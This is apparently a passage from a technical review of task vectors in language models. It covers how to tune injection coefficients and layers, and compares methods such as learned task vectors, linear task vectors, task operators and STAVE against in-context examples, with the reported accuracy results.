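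Accuracy was 72.2% without noise and 75.1% with the standard amount, but ten times as much noise lowered it to 40.5%, well below the unmodified model. By the same calculation as before, that noise vector is about 64% as long as the hidden state, which explains the drop. In a model with longer hidden states, it is better to set the amount of noise by the length of the whole noise vector.

Another ablation used averaged hidden states instead of the sublayer outputs. Accuracy was 56.8%, slightly worse than with no vector. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that accumulation makes the scalars hard to train. A hidden state already contains the outputs of all the layers below it, so adding one at every layer adds the early outputs repeatedly. A full-state vector injected at a single layer doesn't have this problem.

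Injecting at every token and every layer was also important. Using only the last token gave 66.8%, and using only the middle third of the layers gave 64.1%. These settings are closer to an ordinary task vector, so the 75.1% is not a realistic target for one vector at one token.

The scalars usually need training only once per task, and they worked well with vectors from new sets of examples. Training can also start from scalars learned on similar tasks, which raised accuracy on the five-class sentiment task from 39.1% to 43.2%. But all the tests used classification with a fixed list of labels, and Li, Xu and colleagues expect the method to be difficult to extend to open-ended text.

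Gradient descent is hardly worth using for a single coefficient, because a sweep over ten values finds a good one and also shows how performance varies with the coefficient. It becomes worthwhile with dozens of coefficients. Some labelled queries then have to be kept for testing, because the training examples can't also be used to evaluate the result.

### A short procedure

For one vector, one layer and one token, the following steps should be enough:

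1. Set aside about 100 queries with known answers for tuning and at least 200 others for testing.
2. Run the zero-shot prompts and record the average length of the separator's hidden state at each layer. Measure the length of the vector too.
3. Test every layer with a reasonable first coefficient, α = 1 for a function vector or difference vector and α = 2 for a full-state vector. Keep the best three or four layers. If no layer works, repeat the test with a coefficient four times as large.
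4. At each of these layers, test relative strengths of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, using α = ρ‖h‖/‖θ‖. If the best value is at either end of the list, extend the list in that direction.
5. If the model will write more than one word, read some of the answers at each setting and measure the cross-entropy of known good ones. Discard the settings that do too much damage.
6. Find the most accurate of the remaining settings, then choose the smallest coefficient at the same layer whose accuracy is within one standard error of it. With 100 queries and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. Differences smaller than that are mostly noise, and a smaller coefficient does less damage.
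7. Run the test queries once with that setting, and report the relative strength and the layer along with α.

With 32 layers, these steps take about 5,600 short runs on the tuning queries. If the best coefficient differs greatly between groups of prompts, an adaptive coefficient is worth trying. If accuracy is still far below the level reached with examples in the prompt, the problem more likely lies in the vector or the examples used to compute it than in the coefficient.

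## What one fixed vector cannot do, and the methods that go further

Some task vectors remain much less accurate than examples in the prompt at every layer and coefficient. Better examples can help, but on some tasks one fixed vector at one token can't supply everything the model needs. The wrong answers often indicate what is missing. A model that gives the right word in the wrong form has a different problem from one that starts a long answer correctly and then loses the format.

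### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. Their argument starts from linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the step that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. Example i is a pair of vectors, an input x_i and an output y_i. For a query x, the best one-layer model of this kind predicts

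ŷ = (1/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

so each example's output counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. This equals Wx, where W = (1/n) Σ y_i x_iᵀ. Each term y_i x_iᵀ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that it turns every query into a multiple of the same vector, y_i. A sum of several terms can have a higher rank and produce outputs in several directions.

Dong and colleagues then put an arrow between each input and output. They prove that the training loss has zero gradient at a solution where the first layer writes two weighted sums of the examples, x_θ = Σ β_i x_i and y_θ = Σ β_i y_i, into the arrow's hidden state. The small models they trained had weights close to this solution. In a zero-shot prompt, the pair (x_θ, y_θ) is the only example, so W = y_θ x_θᵀ, which has rank one.

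Such a matrix cannot even swap the case of a letter. Let a = (1, 0) stand for "a" and A = (0, 1) for "A". The task is to turn each into the other.

- With two separate examples, W turns a into (0, ½) and A into (½, 0). Both point in exactly the right direction.
- With an equal blend of the two examples, x_θ = y_θ = (½, ½), and W turns both a and A into (¼, ¼).

The blended example identifies the letter but not its case. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a rank-one matrix maps both queries to multiples of the same vector, while the vectors for "a" and "A" point in different directions.

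Dong and colleagues tested whether real models have the same limit by giving LLaMA 7B prompts that mixed both directions of a task, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They compared ten examples in the prompt with a task vector that replaced the arrow's hidden state.

| Task | Forward, examples | Forward, vector | Reverse, examples | Reverse, vector | Mixed, examples | Mixed, vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
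| Lowercase and uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

Mixed prompts are often harder even with examples, but that doesn't explain the vector's losses. Across eight such tasks, the vector achieved 51–67% of the accuracy that examples gave on mixed prompts, and at least 69% on prompts in a single direction. On the letter task, it usually produced the right letter, but the choice of uppercase or lowercase was almost random, as in the toy calculation.

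Copying still worked (98%), and so did antonyms (73%, compared with 83% with examples). Dong and colleagues say their theory allows these exceptions, because a rank-one matrix can turn x into y and y into x if y = x or y = −x.

However, the theory rules out too much. A rank-one matrix turns every query into a multiple of one vector, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet the model did this with 91% accuracy. Such a matrix also couldn't produce antonyms for both "hot" and "big", even if every word were the exact negative of its antonym. The layers above the injection evidently do more with the vector than linear attention allows, so the rank limit is at best an analogy for why the model fails on mixed tasks.

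The dummy query may offer a simpler explanation. If a mixed prompt ends in "D", the hidden state at the last arrow may represent "make this lowercase", which is what "D" requires, rather than "swap the case". Injecting that state would then give the right answer for about half of the queries. Comparing the model's errors after uppercase and lowercase dummy queries could test this.

To address this, Dong and colleagues propose injecting several vectors into a prompt that still has a few examples. For a prompt with N examples, they extract N + 1 vectors from separate prompts and replace the hidden state of every arrow. Each replacement is still a constant. On mixed tasks in LLaMA 13B with one example in the prompt, this method scored 61.8%, one vector at the last arrow scored 60.4%, and no vector scored 44.8%. With four examples, the scores were 72.5%, 70.4% and 67.2%, in the same order.

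An improvement of 1 or 2 points is about as large as the variation between trials, and keeping examples in the prompt reduces the saving. If a program can recognise the task's direction from the query, storing one vector for each direction is probably better, since the one-way vectors already work well.

In the same experiments, adding a single vector made from ten examples to zero-shot prompts gave an average of 72.3% over all five groups of tasks, about the same as using two ordinary examples (72.9%).

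### Replacing tokens other than the separator

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report a result that seems to contradict most work on task vectors. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct prompts with five examples of one task and tried to make it do another task by replacing a hidden state with the average hidden state from ten prompts for that other task. When they replaced the hidden state at one position, the model never switched tasks, whichever of its 28 layers they chose. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from the hidden state at the end of the last example with 100% accuracy.

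Replacing many positions worked for some tasks. In the best-documented pair, the prompt's examples repeated a word and the injected states came from prompts that converted words to uppercase. Cheng and Zhang made the replacements at layer 8 and tested 50 queries:

| Hidden states replaced | Answers in uppercase |
| --- | --- |
| All tokens of the examples | 96% |
| Output tokens of every example | 94% |
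| Input tokens of every example | 0% |

Replacing only the last example also had no effect. By layer 16, the method barely worked, presumably because information about the task had already passed from the examples to the final tokens.

Single-token injection fails in this experiment but succeeds elsewhere for two reasons. The prompts kept their own five examples, so after one replacement the attention heads could still get the original task from the other examples. Cheng and Zhang also made each replacement at either the last token of the final example or the first token of the query, not at the final separator.

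The position is probably the more important of the two. Hendel and colleagues also left conflicting examples in the prompt, but they replaced the final separator's hidden state, and the model switched tasks in 77–95% of cases. If the first query token is replaced instead, the later separator can still attend to the examples, and the query is damaged. Random noise at that token lowered accuracy by 53–100% in the first 15 layers. Cheng and Zhang conclude that steering requires replacement at many positions, but their conclusion doesn't follow for a zero-shot prompt, which has no competing examples.

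Even replacing the hidden state at many positions does not work for most pairs of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs of eight tasks, it switched the task in 16.7% of cases on average, and 40 pairs stayed below 10%. One of the highest scores, 100% for injecting the uppercase task into prompts about doubling numbers, is also doubtful. Numbers have no uppercase form, so copying the query would count as success.

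Transfer between tasks depended more on the format of the answer than on the operation. It failed completely between converting a word to uppercase and converting it to uppercase with a full stop added, but reached 90% between "word word" and "word, word". Cheng and Zhang infer that the example outputs encode a template for the answer rather than an abstract task. Sentiment tasks with different labels, such as "positive" and "good", transferred at 95–100%, so the template can't be tied to particular words.

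### Answers made of several parts

A long answer can require the model to do several things in turn. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a set of 3,096 tasks with 30 generated input–output pairs each. These tasks are far more varied than the usual word pairs. They took task vectors from seven-example prompts in Llama 3 8B and used them to replace the separator's hidden state. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, separately for format and correctness.

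Layer 15 of 32 gave the best average results, but its average correctness mark was still below 3. Format marks were consistently higher. The vector worked for translating a sentence into French and for turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." When the task was to categorise a banana, a pen and a shark, the model listed the three items in different orders. With examples in the prompt, it labelled the banana a fruit and the shark an animal.

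Tikhonov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to examine why one vector may fall short. The model had to turn a description of a car into JSON, a standard text format for data, with the car's colour, city and model in that order. At layer 15, they either replaced only the hidden state at the separator, as usual, or also replaced the hidden states of tokens in the answer, each with a state from an example's answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

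| Next token | No vector | One vector at the separator | Separate vectors in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| the car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| the name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| the car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| the name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| the car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect, but the separate ones did more than copy the example's answer. In one case, a state that preceded "green" in the example led the model to write "red", the colour in the new description. That state therefore contained something like "give the colour now", and the later layers retrieved the colour from the description.

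Since the model computed these states itself, the experiment is decent evidence that it represents the parts of this task separately. It is weaker evidence about complex tasks in general, because a JSON answer has a fixed order. A state from the same place in an example also encodes that place, which may be most of what the model needs to write the field name "city". The fixed order also makes the remedy practical, because a program can select the right fixed vector to inject at each step, which it couldn't do for an essay or a proof without a similar list of places.

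### Training the vector

A task vector doesn't have to come from a prompt with examples. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, find one by gradient descent, choosing θ to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

over zero-shot queries x with known answers y. The model's weights stay fixed. They call the result a Learned Task Vector and abbreviate it to LTV. At inference it goes in by ordinary addition, h := h + θ, so it is still a constant.

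The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on seven tasks: capitals, antonyms, capitalised first letters and four kinds of text classification. Yang, Cho and colleagues describe replacing the hidden state h with h_icl as adding h_icl − h to it.

| Where the vectors go | Replacement | Function vector added | Learned vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
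| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, eight examples in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Eight examples without a vector gave slightly under 80%. The learned vector did better than both extracted ones at every layer, but the 46-point gap in the first row is probably inflated. Layer 16 is halfway up the model, and function vectors usually work best a third of the way up. Training also used the correct answers to many queries, while extraction did not.

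The fifth row shows that injecting everywhere can lower accuracy. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained a different vector for each place, but accuracy was 35 points lower than when they injected at five tokens in one layer. They suspect overfitting on the three simple tasks.

Training requires labelled answers and enough memory to compute gradients through the model. On film-review sentiment, training used up to 43.6 GB of memory, compared with 16.4 GB for inference. The vector, with 4,096 trained numbers, reached 92.9%. LoRA with twice as many reached 91.6%, and prefix tuning, which trains extra entries for the attention heads to read, reached 85.7% with the same number.

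Extracted vectors fail in late layers, but learned ones still have some effect there. To find out why, Yang, Cho and colleagues fitted a matrix M that predicts how a vector changes the final hidden state:

Mθ ≈ h_final(with θ) − h_final(without θ)

One vector can't determine a whole matrix, so to estimate M, the matrix that represents the remaining layers' effect on the learned vector θ, the researchers added random noise to θ and measured the result many times. They then factored M = QΣ, where Q rotates a vector and Σ stretches it. The rotation was large for vectors from early layers, which decoded to irrelevant tokens before it and task-related tokens after it. Vectors from late layers already pointed towards the answer labels, so the remaining layers mainly scaled them and rotated them only a little. A learned vector can therefore work in a late layer by directly making the answer labels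 more likely, without the later computation that an extracted vector triggers.

This analysis used only film-review sentiment, where the possible answers are "positive" and "negative". Yang, Cho and colleagues also built a substitute vector from M to raise both labels at once, and it worked about as well as the learned one at most layers. On this task, the vector may therefore make the model answer with a label at all, while the hidden state's information about the review determines which label. A task like naming capitals needs a different change for each country, which a linear map applied to a constant vector can't provide.

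Another test supports this view of the labels. A vector trained on one true-or-false task scored 46.2% on a second task with the same two labels and at most 1.3% on five tasks with other labels. Guessing between the two labels would score about as well on the second task, so the vector probably transferred the labels and little else. A learned vector shows what a fixed vector can make the later layers do, but the model doesn't necessarily compute anything like that vector when it reads examples.

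### Adding a vector that depends on the query

Another method with the abbreviation LTV works quite differently. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* introduces the Linear Task Vector, which multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a matrix and adds the result:

h := h + Wh

The added vector Wh differs from query to query. The aim is to make the model's output probabilities match those it gives with examples in the prompt. The paper measures the mismatch by KL divergence. Minimising that directly would take many steps of gradient descent, so the paper chooses W to minimise the squared distance between hidden states, and proves that a small distance guarantees a small divergence.

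The fit uses 256 queries without labels. The model processes each query x_j twice, once alone and once after 30 labelled examples, and W minimises

Σ_j ‖h_icl(x_j) − h_zs(x_j) − W h_zs(x_j)‖² + λ‖W‖²

with λ = 5. This is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and it has an exact solution. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, W has almost 17 million entries, but 256 queries can give it a rank of at most 256. Rearranging the solution gives

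Wh = Σ_j c_j(h) · [h_icl(x_j) − h_zs(x_j)]

where the weights c_j depend on how h relates to the zero-shot states of the 256 queries. The method thus adds a blend of difference vectors and chooses the blend separately for each query. An ordinary difference vector uses equal weights every time.

On eight classification tasks, the Linear Task Vector averaged 79.5% in LLaMA 2 13B, 9.2 points above the best of four earlier methods and 3.5 points below prompting with examples. In Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 75.5%, 4.7 points above the best earlier method and 7.2 points below prompting with examples. One of the earlier methods, I2CL, ran with default coefficients instead of learned ones, so the margins over earlier methods apply only to methods without training.

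Fitting W took 43 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 28 for a full-state vector and 199 for a function vector. Each query then took almost exactly as long as a zero-shot prompt and a tenth as long as a prompt with examples. The method was more accurate than LoRA fitted to the same hidden states with ten labelled examples, but with 30 or 50, LoRA was more accurate and took about three times as long to train.

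Its main limit is that it acts at the very end of the model, where no layers remain to retrieve a fact or transform a word. The zero-shot hidden state must therefore already contain whatever distinguishes one answer from another. This is plausible for sentiment or topic, especially since the tests compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, but less so for "Corn →", where the model may never have computed a colour. The good results show that a linear map can reproduce much of the examples' final effect on classification, but not that the model itself applies such a map.

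The measure of mismatch could be useful even without the method. Across four tasks and two models, vectors with lower divergence usually gave higher accuracy, with correlations mostly above 0.6 in absolute value. Computing the divergence doesn't require answers to the test queries, so it could help someone choose between vectors or coefficients when labelled queries are scarce.

W can also come from a larger model. Transferring W from Qwen 2.5 72B to Qwen 2.5 7B raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.0%, although its accuracy on question classification fell by 13 points. The larger model was less accurate than the smaller one on that task when both were given examples.

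### Scaling and adding at each attention head

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from what examples do to an attention head. A head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it attends to. Let u′ be the output when the head can't attend to the examples, and u the output when it can. Then

u = w·u′ + b

where w is the share of attention that still goes to tokens outside the examples, and b is the sum of what the head takes from the examples, weighted by attention. Suppose that a head gives 70% of its attention to examples. It keeps 30% of its former output and adds b to it. A function vector imitates the second effect and leaves out the first.

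This equation is exact for every head, token and prompt, but w and b vary with the query. To get a reusable version, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average both over 32 unlabelled queries, each preceded by the same eight examples. The result is a task operator, which scales and shifts the output of every head in every layer on a zero-shot prompt. Each token in the prompt's template has its own averages, while the query's tokens share one set and the generated tokens share another.

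The stored numbers are constants, but the change to the head's output, (w − 1)u′ + b, depends on u′ and therefore on the hidden states. The method requires no training, and each query takes about as much compute as a zero-shot prompt.

The largest improvements came on tasks where the answer depends on many parts of the input. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | No vector | Full-state vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
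| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Uppercase | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse the input | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
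| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

Most of the improvement on reversal came from intervening at more tokens. In Qwen3 4B, an operator restricted to the template's tokens scored 7.8% on reversal, while the full operator scored 39.1%. On translation, both scored 67.2%. A single vector at the separator is therefore in the right place for simple tasks, but harder tasks also benefit from intervention at the query and the generated tokens.

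Xiong, Sinha and colleagues also tested scaling alone and adding alone at the template's tokens, and both scored 0% on translation, uppercase and reversal. They conclude that a constant addition isn't enough, but they only tested adding at every head in every layer at once. A function vector added at one layer scored 94.5% on the same uppercase task in the same model. Adding everywhere without shrinking the heads' own outputs probably distorts the hidden states, and it also cut accuracy on school mathematics from 74.5% to 34.9%.

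Of the methods in this section, the task operator stays closest to what the model does by itself. Its equation describes the effect of examples exactly, and only the averaging is an approximation. It also reproduces cases where examples don't help, such as the graduate-level science questions, where neither examples nor the operator improved Llama 3.1 8B by more than 3 points.

A weak set of examples also makes the operator less accurate. Across ten sets of examples, its accuracy on removing duplicates in Qwen3 4B averaged 26.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Very long prompts cause another problem, because nearly all attention then goes to the examples and w approaches 0. Computing an operator from each group of eight examples and averaging the operators solves this.

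### Two vectors at the input

STAVE, the method in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, goes back to constant vectors but adds them before the first layer, so they can affect every layer.

STAVE uses two vectors because different tokens need different changes. A vector shared by N tokens is divided by √N at each token, which keeps the total strength fixed. In one test with images, the last token and the words that introduce the answer accounted for 76% of the gradient, which measures how much changing a token would help. With a single shared vector, these tokens would have received less than 2% of the update because the image has so many tokens. STAVE therefore gives them their own vector.

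STAVE is trained on labelled answers, using prompts with and without examples. On the 18 word tasks that Hendel and colleagues introduced, with up to 256 training queries per task, it averaged 91.5% over five models, compared with 90.8% for fifteen examples in the prompt, 75.8% for full-state vectors and 48.2% for function vectors. Using one vector for all tokens instead of two lowered the score by 27.5 points in the third of cases where the two groups of tokens needed the most similar changes, and by 43.7 points in the third where they needed the least similar changes.

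The gains are also large on questions about images. LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, answered 27.7% of VQAv2 questions correctly with no examples, 68.6% with eight examples and 76.1% with STAVE. However, STAVE used 1,000 labelled samples for training. For all the trained methods, the comparison also used the training epoch that scored best on the evaluation questions, which slightly inflates their scores.

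After training, the two vectors save a lot of computation. Idefics2, another such model, took 5.9 seconds to produce its first token and used 68.7 GiB of memory when the prompt had 32 examples. With STAVE, it took 0.1 seconds and used 16.5 GiB, the same as with no examples. STAVE stores only 8,192 numbers per task, but training it requires computing gradients through the whole model.

Like a single learned vector, STAVE mostly shows what a model can be made to do, and much of that is giving answers it already favours. Without the vectors, Idefics2 often ranked the correct first token on VQAv2 highest among the task's possible answers, but almost never wrote it. The vector for the last token and the answer words made the model answer. The other vector put the correct answer first more often, but rarely changed the output when used alone. This suggests that the method will stop helping when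 the model doesn't already favour the correct answer. Another trained method did better on one test of distinguishing similar bird species that were absent from training. That method has 272 times as many parameters and acts in every layer, so it can add visual detail that two constant vectors at the input can't.
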